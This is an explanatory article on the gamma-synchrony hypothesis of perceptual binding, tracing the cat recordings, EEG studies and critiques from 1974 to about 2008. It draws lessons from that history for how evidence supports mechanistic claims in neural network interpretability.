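# The gamma-synchrony hypothesis of perceptual binding and its lessons for neural network interpretability

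## What binding, gamma rhythms and mechanistic claims are

The gamma-synchrony hypothesis is a proposal about how the brain keeps track of which features belong to which object. Different neurons in the visual system respond to different features, such as colour, shape and motion. In the 1980s neuroscientists proposed that neurons coding for features of the same object fire within a few milliseconds of each other, while neurons coding for different objects do not. They suggested that the gamma rhythm, of roughly 30 to 80 cycles a second, sets the timing. The general idea is called binding by synchrony.

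Most direct tests of binding have gone against the hypothesis, but researchers still dispute whether it has failed. Roelfsema (2023), in *Solving the binding problem*, concluded that oscillations and synchrony have nothing to do with binding. Gansel (2022), in *Neural synchrony in cortical networks*, treated millisecond synchrony as widespread in the cortex and important to how the cortex works. The two papers address slightly different questions, since synchrony could matter a good deal to the cortex without binding features.

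The gamma debate is relevant to artificial neural networks because researchers who study them face a similar problem. They measure many interacting units, find a signal that correlates with some behaviour, and must decide whether the signal helps produce it. Neuroscientists have argued about gamma for about four decades, long enough to see which kinds of evidence held up.

### The binding problem

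The binding problem is how a system that codes features separately represents which features belong to the same object. A red square beside a blue circle activates four groups of neurons, which respond to red, blue, square corners and curves. A blue square beside a red circle activates the same four groups, so a list of the active neurons is not enough to tell which scene is in view. The problem hardly arises with only one object in view, because every feature must belong to that object.

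Location alone cannot tell the brain which colour goes with which shape when receptive fields are large. A visual neuron's receptive field is the part of the visual field in which a stimulus changes its firing. If the "red" neurons and the "square" neurons all had small receptive fields, the brain could pair colour with shape wherever the fields coincide. But receptive fields grow from stage to stage along the pathway that recognises objects. Reynolds and Desimone (1999), in *The Role of Neural Mechanisms of Attention in Solving the Binding Problem*, report that they span several degrees of visual angle in area V4, a middle stage, and up to the whole central visual field in the inferior temporal cortex, near the top. The square and the circle then fall inside the same receptive field, and the number of possible wrong pairings grows exponentially with the number of objects there.

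Shadlen and Movshon (1999), in *Synchrony Unbound*, thought that binding features at a single location was the easier version of the problem. Early visual areas form maps of the visual field, so a colour and an orientation at one spot are already linked by their location. They saw the real difficulty in binding across space, where the brain must decide which of many separate contours, some partly hidden, belong to the same object. The red square is the simplest illustration of binding, but many of the experiments on synchrony concern contours.

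The brain has neurons for some combinations of features, but it has too few to give every combination its own. Roelfsema points to neurons that respond only to red vertical lines, and to neurons at higher stages that respond to familiar kinds of object, such as zebras. But suppose objects vary in colour, shape, size, position and direction of motion, with twenty values of each. Coding the features separately takes 100 kinds of neuron, while having one neuron per combination takes 20⁵, or 3.2 million. An object with two such parts has about five trillion versions, and the human brain has fewer than a hundred billion neurons. People also see unfamiliar objects as wholes at first sight, before any neuron could have specialised in them.

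The brain seems to need some flexible way of marking features as belonging together. According to the synchrony hypothesis, each neuron carries two signals. Its firing rate, the number of spikes it emits per second, reflects how well the stimulus suits it, and the timing of those spikes marks which group it belongs to at that moment. Several objects could then be marked separately at the same time. In the main rival hypothesis, binding by rate enhancement, the neurons that code for an object's features all raise their firing rates, which sets that object apart from the rest of the scene without a separate timing signal. Roelfsema, who favours this view, links the rise in firing to attention spreading over the object.

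### When binding goes wrong

People sometimes see the right features in the wrong combinations. The psychologists Anne Treisman and Hilary Schmidt induced such errors in 1982 and named them illusory conjunctions. Treisman later described the method in *Visual Coding of Features and Objects*. Participants saw a brief flash of coloured letters and two digits. They had to report the digits first and then any letters they had seen, with their colours, which forced them to divide their attention. On about a third of trials they paired a letter with another letter's colour, nearly as often as they got a pairing right. A participant might report a brown T after seeing a blue T and a brown R.

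Guessing could produce some of these mistakes, so Treisman and Schmidt needed a baseline. Henderson and McClelland (2020) describe one of the experiments in *Intrusions into the shadow of attention*. Four coloured shapes appeared between two black digits, and a cue picked out one shape for the participant to describe. An answer that included a feature from one of the other shapes counted as a conjunction error, while one that included a feature absent from the display counted as a feature error. Guessing should produce both kinds, so feature errors served as the baseline. Participants made more conjunction errors than feature errors, and the excess disappeared in a version without the digit task. Treisman took this as evidence that attention binds features.

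That last step is open to doubt. Navon and Ehrlich (1995), in *Illusory conjunctions*, pointed out that the two versions also differed in how long the display lasted, how sure people were of the location and how soon they answered. Henderson and McClelland add that many errors in later studies involve close neighbours, and they attribute these to crowding, the interference between nearby items outside the centre of gaze. Such errors occur even when displays last 15 seconds. Errors between widely spaced items are harder to explain away. In one of their own experiments, these became less common when people reported the letter before the digits but still occurred, so memory failure cannot fully explain them.

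Two strokes injured the parietal and occipital lobes on both sides of patient R.M.'s brain. Reynolds and Desimone report that R.M. often swapped the colours of two letters, even after looking at them for up to ten seconds. Artificial networks can make similar errors. When Roelfsema asked the image generator DALL·E 2 for a blue zebra and a red giraffe, it drew a red zebra and a blue giraffe.

This is fair evidence that registering features and pairing them are separate tasks. It does not show how neurons represent the pairing, and synchrony, firing rate and attention are all still possible explanations.

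### Spikes, rhythms and correlograms

A neuron signals to other neurons with spikes, electrical pulses that last about a millisecond. A fine electrode close to a cell can pick up its individual spikes. The slower part of the voltage at the same electrode is the local field potential, the summed electrical signal of many nearby cells. It is often more sensitive than spikes for detecting a rhythm shared by two brain areas, but it does not identify which neurons fired, or when.

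A gamma rhythm has 30 to 80 cycles a second (some papers use a wider range), so each cycle lasts about 12 to 33 milliseconds. Rhythm is different from synchrony. Two neurons that both fire 40 times a second are rhythmic but not synchronous if one is always half a cycle behind the other. Neurons can also fire together at irregular moments, without any rhythm. Binding by gamma synchrony requires both rhythm and synchrony.

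The standard test for coincidence is the cross-correlogram, a count of how often one neuron fires at each time lag before or after another. *Cell-type specific pallial circuits shape categorical tuning responses in the crow telencephalon* uses a typical method for pairs of neurons recorded at the same time. It measures the delay from every spike of the first neuron to every spike of the second, sorts the delays into one-millisecond bins, and adds up the counts from all trials. A peak at zero lag means the two cells tended to fire together. Further peaks at 25, 50 and 75 milliseconds point to a rhythm of 40 cycles a second.

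A peak in the raw correlogram proves little, because when a picture appears on a screen, cells throughout the visual system fire at once whether or not they are connected. *Fixational Eye Movements Enhance the Precision of Visual Information*, a study of the primate retina, corrects for this effect. Researchers shuffle the trials, pairing the first neuron's spikes on one trial with the second neuron's spikes on another. This preserves correlations that the stimulus produces in the same way on every trial but removes coordination specific to a single trial. Subtracting the shuffled correlogram from the raw one leaves the correlation that the repeated stimulus does not explain.

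In symbols, let S₁(t) and S₂(t) be the number of spikes that each neuron fires in time bin t of a trial, let P₁(t) and P₂(t) be the averages of those numbers over all trials, and let angle brackets stand for an average over trials. The corrected correlogram at lag τ is

V(τ) = ⟨ Σₜ S₁(t) · S₂(t + τ) ⟩ − Σₜ P₁(t) · P₂(t + τ)

Suppose a flash makes each of two neurons fire in a particular time bin on half of 100 trials. If the stimulus is all they share, both should fire in that bin on about 25 trials. If both fire on 40, the correction subtracts 25 and leaves an excess of 15. Neurons with higher firing rates also coincide more often, so many laboratories divide the result by a measure of the two firing rates, as in *Functional interactions among neurons within single columns of macaque V1*.

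The subtraction removes only what repeats from trial to trial. If both cells respond late on some trials, or are both more excitable on others, a peak can remain even without precise coordination of their spikes. As Brody notes in *Correlations Without Synchrony*, a peak strictly indicates only that the two spike trains were not independent.

### Measuring and changing a neural network

An artificial neural network is a program made of simple units arranged in layers, each of which computes a number from the numbers in earlier layers. These numbers, called activations, change with every input, while the weights, which are the connection strengths set by training, stay fixed. Mechanistic interpretability is research that explains a trained network's behaviour in terms of its internal representations and computations. Unlike neuroscientists, interpretability researchers can read every activation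 exactly and run the same input again with just one of them changed.

Interpretability researchers often look for features. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as that a text is in French. Researchers commonly treat it as a direction in the space of activations, which is a particular pattern across many units. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) concede in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that the field has no satisfying formal definition of a feature. A circuit is a set of components and the connections between them that together carry out a task, such as identifying the recipient in a sentence about giving.

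Researchers train a probe to find a feature they already have in mind. They label a set of inputs (French or not French, for example), collect the network's activations on them, and train a simple classifier to predict the label from the activations. If the classifier succeeds, the activations contain information about the label, but the network may not use it. Sharkey and colleagues recommend probes only as a source of hypotheses.

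A probe cannot turn up a feature that nobody thought to label. For that, the most popular tool in early 2025 was the sparse autoencoder, a second, smaller network with two layers. It rewrites a vector of activations x as a weighted sum of learned directions:

x ≈ a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + … + aₙdₙ

The first layer computes the weights a and the second holds the directions d. The directions usually far outnumber the entries of x. Training pushes the sum to match x while keeping almost all the weights at zero. Researchers hope that each direction will then match one feature, but the training doesn't guarantee it.

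Other methods change the network and observe the effect. Ablation removes a component or sets its activations to zero. Activation patching swaps in activations from a different input. Sharkey and colleagues give an example with two prompts that ask for the capitals of France and Italy. A researcher runs the Italy prompt and saves one component's activations, then runs the France prompt with those activations in place of the component's own. If the answer changes from Paris to Rome, that component carries information that distinguishes the two prompts. The test does not detect information the prompts share, such as the fact that the answer is a city.

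### From a signal to a mechanism

A mechanistic claim is a claim about which parts of a system produce a behaviour, what each part does and how they are organised. Evidence for such claims falls into four levels, ordered by strength.

| Claim | Gamma synchrony | A neural network |
|---|---|---|
| The signal is present | Neurons in the visual cortex fire in synchrony at gamma frequencies | A probe can read the language of a text from the activations |
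| It varies with the behaviour | Synchrony is stronger when an animal sees two contours as one object | The "French" activation is stronger when the model answers in French |
| The system uses it | Changing the synchrony changes which contours the animal groups | Ablating or patching the activation changes the language of the answer |
| It plays the stated role | Synchrony is what marks the contours as one object for later stages | Later layers select the language of the answer from this activation |

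Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, draw similar distinctions for both brains and artificial networks, and also ask how the roles of different parts fit together. Their examples show that evidence for a weaker claim can easily fail to support a stronger one. Researchers can read the category of an object from activity across much of the human visual system, but only some of those signals predict how people categorise it, and as far as anyone can tell, the brain doesn't use the rest.

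A signal can also vary with a behaviour without causing it. Engine noise rises with a car's speed, for example, but muffling the noise does not slow the car. Only an intervention can show whether the signal is a cause, so ablation and patching give stronger evidence than probes, and experiments that alter the timing of spikes give stronger evidence than recordings.

Interventions can also mislead. Hu and colleagues describe work on zebra finches in which suddenly silencing one brain region stopped the birds from singing properly, but birds with permanent damage to the same region recovered. The sudden silencing had disrupted circuits further along, which made the region's own contribution to song look larger than it was. The experiment showed that singing depended on the region in some sense, but left the region's role unclear.

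Hu and colleagues advise researchers who want to reach the top rung to name the operation a part is supposed to perform and work out what else must then be true, including what should stay the same. This approach suits binding by synchrony. If spike timing marks which features belong together, then shifting the timing while holding firing rates constant should change which features an animal groups but should not affect its ability to detect individual features.

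## 1974 to 1989: the synchrony proposal and the first recordings in cats

Theorists proposed that spike timing could bind features well before anyone had recorded the synchrony this would require. Charles Legéndy, Peter Milner and Christoph von der Malsburg reached the idea independently, according to *From Simple Receptors to Complex Multimodal Percepts* (Velik, 2012). Milner, a psychologist at McGill University, proposed it in 1974 as part of a model of how the brain recognises shapes. He suggested that cells responding to the same figure fire together, and out of step with cells responding to any other figure.

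Von der Malsburg proposed a more general theory in *The Correlation Theory of Brain Function* (1981). Brain theory at the time described a mental state by which cells were active. He objected that this can't express relations between the cells, such as that two of them represent parts of the same object. In 2021, he gave a non-visual example in which three active neurons stand for "John", "loves" and "Mary". Their activity alone doesn't distinguish "John loves Mary" from "Mary loves John". In 1981 he had offered the separation of a figure from its background only as a sample case, but Shadlen and Movshon note that it became the theory's most lasting application.

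### How a timing tag would work

In the example of the red square and the blue circle, if the gamma rhythm has a cycle of 25 milliseconds, the "red" and "square" neurons might fire at 0, 25 and 50 milliseconds, and the "blue" and "curve" neurons at 12, 37 and 62. All four groups are active at the same rate, but their timing shows which colour goes with which shape. If the colours swap, the "red" neurons start firing with the "curve" neurons instead. The brain needs no new neuron for the new combination, because the same neuron can fire in sync with different neurons from one moment to the next.

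Both objects stay represented throughout because their groups of neurons fire in turn within each cycle. The number of objects that fit in a cycle depends on how precise the timing is. If each group needs a separate 5-millisecond window, a 25-millisecond cycle has room for five objects.

Later neurons must be able to detect the tag. An incoming spike briefly raises a neuron's voltage, and the neuron fires only if the voltage reaches a threshold. Suppose each spike adds one unit, the effect decays with a time constant of 5 milliseconds, and the threshold is 1.5 units. Two spikes that arrive together raise the voltage by 2 units, so the neuron fires. If they arrive 12 milliseconds apart, the voltage peaks at only 1 + e^(−12/5), or about 1.09, so the neuron does not fire. A neuron that receives input from "red" and "curve" cells would therefore respond to a red circle but not to a red square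 beside a blue circle.

Nothing in this scheme requires a frequency of 40 cycles a second, or even a regular rhythm. Gamma entered the hypothesis through the recordings.

### A model of two voices

How the right neurons would come to fire together is less obvious. Von der Malsburg and Schneider (1986) offered an answer for hearing with a computer model in *A Neural Cocktail-Party Processor*. The ear splits sound into frequency components, so when two people talk at once, the brain must work out which components belong to which speaker.

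The model has 20 excitatory cells, one for each component, and two sounds supply ten components each. These cells all excite one another. They also excite one more cell, which stands for a pool of inhibitory neurons and inhibits all 20. The components of one voice start, or change in loudness, at the same time, and this shared timing is the clue to the correct grouping.

A cell that receives sound builds up activity in a burst, switches off, and after a rest begins again. Its activity E changes in steps of roughly a millisecond:

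Eᵢ(t + 1) = Nᵢ(t) · [ Aᵢ(t) + 0.89 Eᵢ(t) + Σⱼ sᵢⱼ(t) Eⱼ(t) − 0.22 H(t) ]

Here A is the input from the ear, which is 0.1 if the cell's component is present and 0 otherwise. The sum is the total excitation from the other cells, where sᵢⱼ is the strength of the connection from cell j to cell i. H is the activity of the inhibitory cell, and N is 1 during a burst and 0 during the rest period that follows. The program also adds a little random noise and sets any negative total to zero.

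Excitation pulls the bursts of different cells together in time, while inhibition limits how many cells can be active at once. If two cells are slightly out of step, excitation outweighs inhibition and they synchronise. If the delay between their bursts exceeds a threshold, it grows from one burst to the next until the cells alternate. Cells that one voice switches on at the same moment tend to stay synchronised, and the cells for the two voices end up alternating.

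The connections also change while the sound is playing. Each time a cell finishes a burst, the program compares its timing with that of the other active cells. When bursts last half of each period T, the change in a connection is proportional to cos(2πΔt/T), where Δt is the delay between the ends of the two bursts. With a period of 25 milliseconds, a delay of 2 milliseconds gives a factor of about 0.88 and strengthens the connection, while a delay of 12 milliseconds gives about −0.99 and weakens it. Stronger connections produce tighter synchrony, which strengthens them further. Von der Malsburg and Schneider assumed that these changes would take fractions of a second and fade over about a minute, so the grouping would persist through a stretch of sound with no new grouping cues.

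They acknowledged in their paper that they had to postulate such fast changes in synapses. Experimenters later pursued synchrony and largely ignored this half of the proposal. Von der Malsburg suspected this was because rapid changes in connection strength are difficult to measure.

The model shows that a network can sort its cells into synchronous groups without outside direction, but the task was easy because the components of each voice already shared their timing. The parts of a motionless object give the brain no such clue. Von der Malsburg and Schneider also left out sounds with overlapping components, so no cell had to represent both voices at once.

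### Rhythms in the visual cortex

Researchers already knew about gamma rhythms. *Finding synchrony in the desynchronized EEG* (Ahmed and Cash, 2013) traces the name to a 1938 paper by Herbert Jasper and Howard Andrews, who saw faint waves of 35 to 45 cycles a second in recordings from the human scalp. Walter Freeman and his colleagues later found that cells in the olfactory system oscillate at gamma frequencies in response to smells. In 1987 Charles Gray and Wolf Singer, at the Max Planck Institute for Brain Research in Frankfurt, reported a similar rhythm in the visual cortex of cats.

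Neurons in the cat's visual cortex respond best to a line or edge at a particular angle, and those that prefer the same angle sit together in columns that run through the depth of the cortex. Gray and Singer published the full account of the rhythm in 1989, in *Stimulus-specific neuronal oscillations in orientation columns of cat visual cortex*. They moved bars of light across the receptive fields of neurons in areas 17 and 18, the first two visual areas. When the bar had the angle the neurons preferred, their probability of firing rose and fell about 40 times a second. The spikes were synchronized with an oscillation in the local field potential at the same electrode, which was largest when the bar matched the preferred angle and direction of movement of the cells nearby.

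Gray and Singer also recorded from the part of the thalamus that relays signals from the eyes to the cortex. They found no rhythmic firing there between 20 and 70 cycles a second, and inferred that the cortex itself generates the rhythm.

A rhythm within one column cannot bind features across space, since the column's neurons all respond to much the same feature in the same place. Binding by synchrony requires separate columns to fire together. In a chapter of *Principles of Cortical Network Organization*, von der Malsburg and Singer (1988) explained why they expected this to happen. Long-range fibres running parallel to the cortical surface connect distant columns. Young animals have too many of these fibres, and visual experience prunes them. A long contour activates many columns with the same preferred angle at once, so the fibres between those columns should survive. A figure that matched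 the surviving connections would then make the whole cluster of columns resonate together. When they wrote the chapter, they had "not yet seen them in action".

In the same year, a group in Marburg led by Reinhard Eckhorn reported signs of such coordination. They placed arrays of 7 or 19 fine electrodes, a quarter to a third of a millimetre apart, in areas 17 and 18 of cats, and recorded spikes and local field potentials at several sites at once. Visual stimuli produced rhythms of 35 to 85 cycles a second. The rhythms at two sites could keep a steady relation when the neurons shared at least one preference, such as for the angle of a line. This occurred within a column, between neighbouring patches of cortex, and between the two areas.

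### One bar or two

The best-known experiment followed in 1989, when Gray and Singer, now working with Peter König and Andreas Engel, recorded from pairs of sites in area 17 of cats. The sites were 2 to 7 millimetres apart, according to Ahmed and Cash. Each electrode picked up spikes from a small cluster of neurons. The receptive fields at two sites could be completely separate, but pairs that fired in synchrony often responded best to bars at almost the same angle. A single long bar could therefore cross both fields and strongly activate the neurons at both sites.

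The team compared three stimuli. Two used a pair of short bars, one crossing each receptive field, which moved in either opposite directions or the same direction. The third was a single long bar that swept across both fields and the space between them. The neurons at both sites responded in all three conditions, but their synchrony differed. The cross-correlogram was flat for bars moving in opposite directions, had weak peaks for bars moving in the same direction, and had strong peaks for the single bar. On average, the central peak was at a lag of zero.

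The strength of the synchrony followed two rules of grouping that Gestalt psychologists had described decades earlier. The rule of common fate groups things that move together, and the rule of continuity groups the parts of an unbroken line. People tend to see two bars moving apart as separate objects, two bars moving together as related, and a continuous bar as one object.

Comparing the long bar with the two bars moving together is more informative than the comparison with opposite motion, because reversing a bar also changes the stimulus inside one of the receptive fields. With the long bar and with the two bars moving together, each field contains a piece of bar at the same angle, moving in the same direction. The two conditions differ in whether light fills the gap between the fields, so the synchrony depended on something outside the area to which either cluster responded directly.

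Even the cleaner comparison changes more than the grouping. A long bar also activates neurons whose receptive fields lie in the gap, and these could pass the rhythm from one site to the other. This chain might be how the brain binds the parts of a contour, or it might be a side effect of stimulating a continuous strip of cortex. Both accounts predict the same correlograms here.

The flat correlogram for opposite motion also differs from what the 1986 model would produce. In the model, cells that represent different sounds take turns firing, which would produce peaks away from zero. A flat correlogram means that the two clusters fired with no consistent timing relative to each other. This is enough to tell the clusters apart on average, but unrelated rhythms will sometimes coincide by chance, and a later neuron would have to avoid treating those moments as binding.

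### Across areas and hemispheres

Two experiments published in 1991 extended the finding to neurons farther apart. Features such as shape and motion depend partly on different visual areas, so binding them by synchrony would require synchrony between those areas. Engel, Kreiter and colleagues (1991), in *Synchronization of oscillatory neuronal responses between striate and extrastriate visual cortical areas*, recorded from area 17 and a region of the cat's suprasylvian cortex that specialises in motion. Neurons in the two areas could fire in synchrony, and the synchrony was sensitive to whether the stimulus was continuous and whether its parts moved together.

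The other experiment compared the two hemispheres of the brain. Each receives the opposite half of the visual field, so an object in the centre of view activates both. Engel and his colleagues found that neurons in area 17 of the left and right hemispheres could synchronise with little or no lag, but not in cats whose corpus callosum, the main bundle of fibres between the hemispheres, had been cut. This suggests that the synchrony comes from connections within the cortex, because a shared rhythm from deeper in the brain should have kept the two sides synchronised after the cut.

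### Why the recordings persuaded people

The hypothesis was appealing largely because it had predicted a finding rather than being devised to explain one. Milner and von der Malsburg had argued for synchrony on theoretical grounds, and a 1988 chapter by von der Malsburg and Singer predicted it between columns with matching preferences before the Frankfurt group published recordings of it. The theorists had not predicted the frequency, however, since the chapter already cited the rhythm of 40 to 60 cycles a second that Gray and Singer had found within single columns.

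The lack of a lag was also striking. Signals take time to travel several millimetres through the cortex, so if one site drove the other, the driving site's spikes should come first. Two clusters that excite each other can synchronise with no lag, as the cells in the 1986 model do, but so can two sites driven by a third source. In 2013, Ahmed and Cash listed common input, feedback from higher areas and long-range connections within the cortex among several possible explanations of long-range synchrony, and they described the question as still open.

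The stimulus reaching both sites at once could not alone explain the synchrony. Velik notes that the synchrony begins at a variable time after the stimulus appears, so subtracting the shuffled correlogram should not remove it.

The hypothesis also offered an answer to the binding problem, which neuroscientists already recognised, and researchers could test it with electrodes. Eckhorn later wrote that it attracted attention when his group and the Frankfurt group found synchronous gamma activity in anaesthetised cats. Studies of awake monkeys followed in the 1990s, though some laboratories failed to find the gamma rhythm in the monkeys.

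### From synchrony to binding

The recordings showed that clusters of neurons in separate parts of the cat's visual cortex can fire in synchrony at gamma frequencies, and that how strongly they synchronize depends on the stimulus as a whole. The evidence was good because two laboratories found coordinated rhythms with different equipment, and the Frankfurt group found synchrony within an area, between areas and between hemispheres.

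Most of the cats were under anaesthesia and none had a task to perform, so none reported whether it saw one bar or two. The synchrony appeared to match how people group the same bars when they look at them. The experiments therefore related synchrony to properties of the stimulus, and the link to what an animal perceives was an inference. Velik also reports that critics worried the anaesthesia itself might have produced the correlations.

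The claim that the brain uses the synchrony was a further inference. Von der Malsburg and Singer proposed that visual experience leaves strong connections between columns that long contours often activate together. If so, those columns would tend to synchronise whenever a long contour appeared, even if no later neuron responded to the synchrony. None of these experiments altered the synchrony to test whether the brain used it. Critics later objected, too, that synchrony might only signal which features belong together after some other process had worked it out.

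Gray and Singer were cautious about this step, suggesting only that oscillations may provide a general way to coordinate activity in separate regions of the cortex. Aertsen and Arndt (1993), reviewing the early experiments, listed "feature linking" and a "bridge to cognition" among the functions that had been suggested for synchrony. The Marburg group went further. In *Feature linking via stimulus-evoked oscillations*, Eckhorn, Reitboeck and colleagues (1989) wrote that until recently no known mechanism could explain how the brain links local features into whole percepts, and that they had now found such principles in the cat. A year later, in *Feature Linking via Synchronization Among Distributed Assemblies*, Eckhorn (1990) proposed synchronisation as a general principle for coding associations within and between the senses. In 2021, von der Malsburg called the recordings of this period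 "first intriguing experimental hints".

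## 1990 to 2008: how the claim spread and which measurements misled

In 1990 the hypothesis grew from an account of vision into one of consciousness. During the 1990s researchers linked gamma synchrony to perception in awake cats and in people. Other laboratories published results that did not fit the hypothesis, and by 2008 critics had identified three errors that could make gamma synchrony appear where there was none.

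### From binding to consciousness

Francis Crick, who helped discover the structure of DNA, and the neuroscientist Christof Koch made the larger claim in *Towards a neurobiological theory of consciousness* (1990). They gave the example of listening to a friend. Different areas of the brain register the movement of the friend's face, its colour and the words, yet the listener perceives one person. Crick and Koch proposed that attention selects an object and makes the neurons for its features fire together at 40 to 70 cycles a second. These oscillations would then activate working memory, which holds a few items for some seconds, and the person would become aware of the object. They acknowledged that no experiment supported the idea that the oscillations themselves activate working memory.

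They thought oscillations were needed only for combinations of features a person had not met before. A neuron that responds to a line already combines a set of points, and practice builds strong connections between the neurons for familiar things such as letters.

Attention played no part in von der Malsburg and Schneider's 1986 model. Singer's group in Frankfurt disagreed with Crick and Koch about attention's role, arguing in *Does Time Help to Understand Consciousness?* (Engel, Fries and colleagues, 1999) that the brain must bind features and separate objects before attention can select one. Supporters of synchrony were thus divided over whether attention produces synchrony or depends on it.

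### Rivalry in awake cats

Crick and Koch recommended binocular rivalry as one experiment. When each eye views a different picture, people usually see one picture for a second or so and then the other, although neither picture changes. A neural signal that changes with what they see is therefore more than a response to the stimulus.

*Synchronization of oscillatory responses in visual cortex correlates with perception* (Fries, Roelfsema and colleagues, 1997) applied the idea to awake cats that had squinted since early life. Such cats perceive the signals from their two eyes in alternation. The team recorded from the primary visual cortex while showing one eye a moving pattern and then adding a conflicting pattern for the other. A cat's eyes follow a moving pattern by reflex, so their movements indicated which pattern it saw. A related study of thirteen cats, *Conditions of perceptual selection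 and suppression during interocular rivalry*, used the same reflex.

When the second pattern appeared, neurons responding to the pattern that the cat still saw became more synchronous, while those responding to the other pattern became less synchronous. Average firing rates did not change in the same way, which counted against the idea that neurons responding to the perceived pattern instead fire more.

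The result filled a gap in the earlier work, because these cats were awake and their behaviour showed what they perceived. But the experiment used rivalry, in which each eye sees a different pattern and the two compete for perception. It linked synchrony to the pattern the cat perceived, and did not test which features the cat joined into one object.

Engel and colleagues went further and suggested that synchrony may be one of the necessary conditions for awareness, and in a 1999 paper they answered several critics of this suggestion. Ian Gold objected that whatever an animal consciously perceives is also bound, so the experiment with cats could not show whether synchrony served binding or consciousness. Engel and colleagues replied that binding can occur without consciousness. Some people with damage to the visual cortex respond to things they say they can't see, and their responses suggest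 that the brain has bound the features of those things. A different experiment could therefore separate binding from consciousness, but the experiment with cats had not done so.

Valerie Hardcastle argued that synchrony might accompany awareness without helping to produce it, or might contribute only as remotely as the brain's oxygen supply does. Engel and colleagues agreed that they had not shown synchrony to be a cause. Showing this would require removing the synchrony while leaving every other relevant feature of the neural activity unchanged, and they thought such an experiment in vertebrates was very unlikely in the near future.

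### Gamma on the human scalp

Studies of people mostly used electroencephalography (EEG), which records voltages from electrodes on the scalp. Ahmed and Cash note that the local field potential inside the brain is typically about ten times as large as these signals, and that faster brain rhythms tend to have smaller amplitudes. Because gamma is fast, it is among the hardest rhythms to detect through the skull.

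Researchers distinguish two gamma responses to a picture (Tan, Lana and Uhlhaas, 2013, *High-frequency neural oscillations and visual processing deficits in schizophrenia*). The evoked response comes about 70 to 120 milliseconds after the picture appears. Its peaks fall at the same moments on every trial, so it remains when researchers average the voltages across trials. The induced response comes at about 200 to 400 milliseconds, and its peaks fall at different moments on different trials, so averaging the voltages would cancel it. Researchers measure it by calculating the strength of the gamma rhythm on each trial and then averaging the strengths. Synchrony in the cat recordings also began at variable times, so the induced response looked like the better candidate for binding.

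Catherine Tallon-Baudry and colleagues tested this in *Stimulus Specificity of Phase-Locked and Non-Phase-Locked 40 Hz Visual Responses* (1996). Eight people saw an ordinary triangle, an illusory triangle or a display with no triangle. The illusory triangle, known as a Kanizsa triangle, has notched discs at its corners, and people see edges between them that are not there. Participants had to attend to the shapes because their task was to count how often another figure appeared, an illusory triangle with curved sides. The evoked (phase-locked) response was the same for all three displays. The induced (non-phase-locked) response, at about 280 milliseconds, was stronger for both triangles than for the display without one.

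A stronger rhythm at one electrode does not establish synchrony between distant areas. For that, researchers used a measure of phase locking. The phase φ of a rhythm is its position within the current cycle, and over N trials the phase locking between electrodes 1 and 2 is

R = | (1/N) Σₙ exp(i(φ₁ₙ − φ₂ₙ)) |

R is 1 if the difference in phase is the same on every trial, and close to 0 if it is random. The formula does not include the strength of either rhythm.

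In 1999, Eugenio Rodriguez and colleagues measured gamma phase locking while people looked at stark black-and-white pictures that most people see as a face when upright and as meaningless patches when upside down. About a quarter of a second after a picture appeared, phase locking between distant electrodes rose more if people saw a face. It then dropped, and rose again around the time they pressed a button, whether or not they had seen a face. Because the second rise accompanied a movement, it suggests that phase locking was not specific to binding visual features.

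Another EEG study, by Antti Revonsuo's group, complicated the link between gamma and awareness. The group recorded from people looking at random-dot stereograms, pairs of dot patterns that fuse into a single figure with depth. Gamma activity rose while people were fusing the patterns, but once they were just viewing the fused figure, it was no stronger than for patterns that formed no figure. Engel and colleagues suggested that practice had made the task easy, and that Revonsuo's group should have measured coherence between electrodes as well as the strength of gamma at each one. They also considered the result compatible with their view that synchrony matters most while the brain is selecting what to perceive.

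### Crick and Koch draw back

In *A framework for consciousness*, Crick and Koch (2003) also gave synchrony a smaller and more temporary role. They wrote that they "no longer think" synchronised firing, including 40-cycle oscillations, "is a sufficient condition" for the neural correlate of consciousness, by which they meant the smallest set of neural events that gives rise to a particular aspect of what someone perceives.

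That sentence leaves open whether synchrony is necessary, but the rest of the passage suggests that they doubted this too. They now described perception as a competition between coalitions, groups of neurons that support one another's activity. They thought synchrony probably helps a new coalition compete but may not be needed once the coalition has won. It might also be absent when there is little competition, as with a single bar in an empty field. This example fits poorly with the 1989 recordings, in which a single bar had produced the strongest synchrony.

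Crick and Koch also changed their account of binding. They now proposed that an object's features are bound because the neurons representing them belong to the same coalition, with no need for a separate timing signal. They described the extent and significance of synchronised firing in the cortex as still controversial, and they cited no decisive experiment against their earlier view.

### Early results that did not fit

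Some of that controversy concerned the original recordings in cats. Gray and Singer had tested for rhythm by fitting a fading wave to the first few peaks of a cell's autocorrelogram, which counts the intervals between the cell's spikes. *Oscillatory Discharge in the Visual System* (Ghose and Freeman, 1992) showed that such a wave can fit well even when no frequency stands out. Ghose and Freeman used a stricter test on single neurons in anaesthetised cats. They measured the strength of every frequency up to 500 cycles a second and called a cell oscillatory only if its largest gamma peak was more than 1.5 times the background noise.

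By this standard, 147 of 342 cortical cells oscillated during some part of their response. The rhythms were unstable. One cell fired at 60 cycles a second on one trial, at 30 several trials later, and then at 60 again. A neuron receiving these signals would have trouble using a code based on frequency, though the cells in a group could stay synchronized if their frequencies changed together.

Ghose and Freeman then compared a coherent stimulus, a large grating that drifted smoothly across the receptive field, with an incoherent one, small bars flashed one at a time in random places. If oscillations help link the parts of a pattern, more cells should oscillate in response to the grating than to the bars. Of 89 oscillating cells tested with both, 36 oscillated only to the bars, 22 only to the grating, and 31 to both. A split at least as uneven as 36 to 22 would occur by chance almost one time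 in ten, so the result is better evidence that oscillation doesn't favor coherent stimuli than that it favors incoherent ones.

Ghose and Freeman also failed to confirm an earlier report by Gray and his colleagues that oscillations grow stronger when both eyes see the stimulus. Gray's group had based this on 9 of 16 recordings. In Ghose and Freeman's larger sample of 98 cells, 38 oscillated more strongly with both eyes and 34 with one.

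These numbers describe rhythm within single cells, and Ghose and Freeman did not test whether distant cells fired together. Two cells can both be rhythmic without firing at the same moment. In the thalamus, Ghose and Freeman recorded two neighbouring cells that both fired 53 times a second, with one tending to follow the other by 4 milliseconds. A neuron can also join a shared rhythm on so few cycles that its own spikes may not reveal the rhythm. Flashing single bars at random is a poor test of grouping across space, because there are never two bars to group. Ghose and Freeman also scored each cell by its most rhythmic stretch of recording, which made chance peaks more likely to count.

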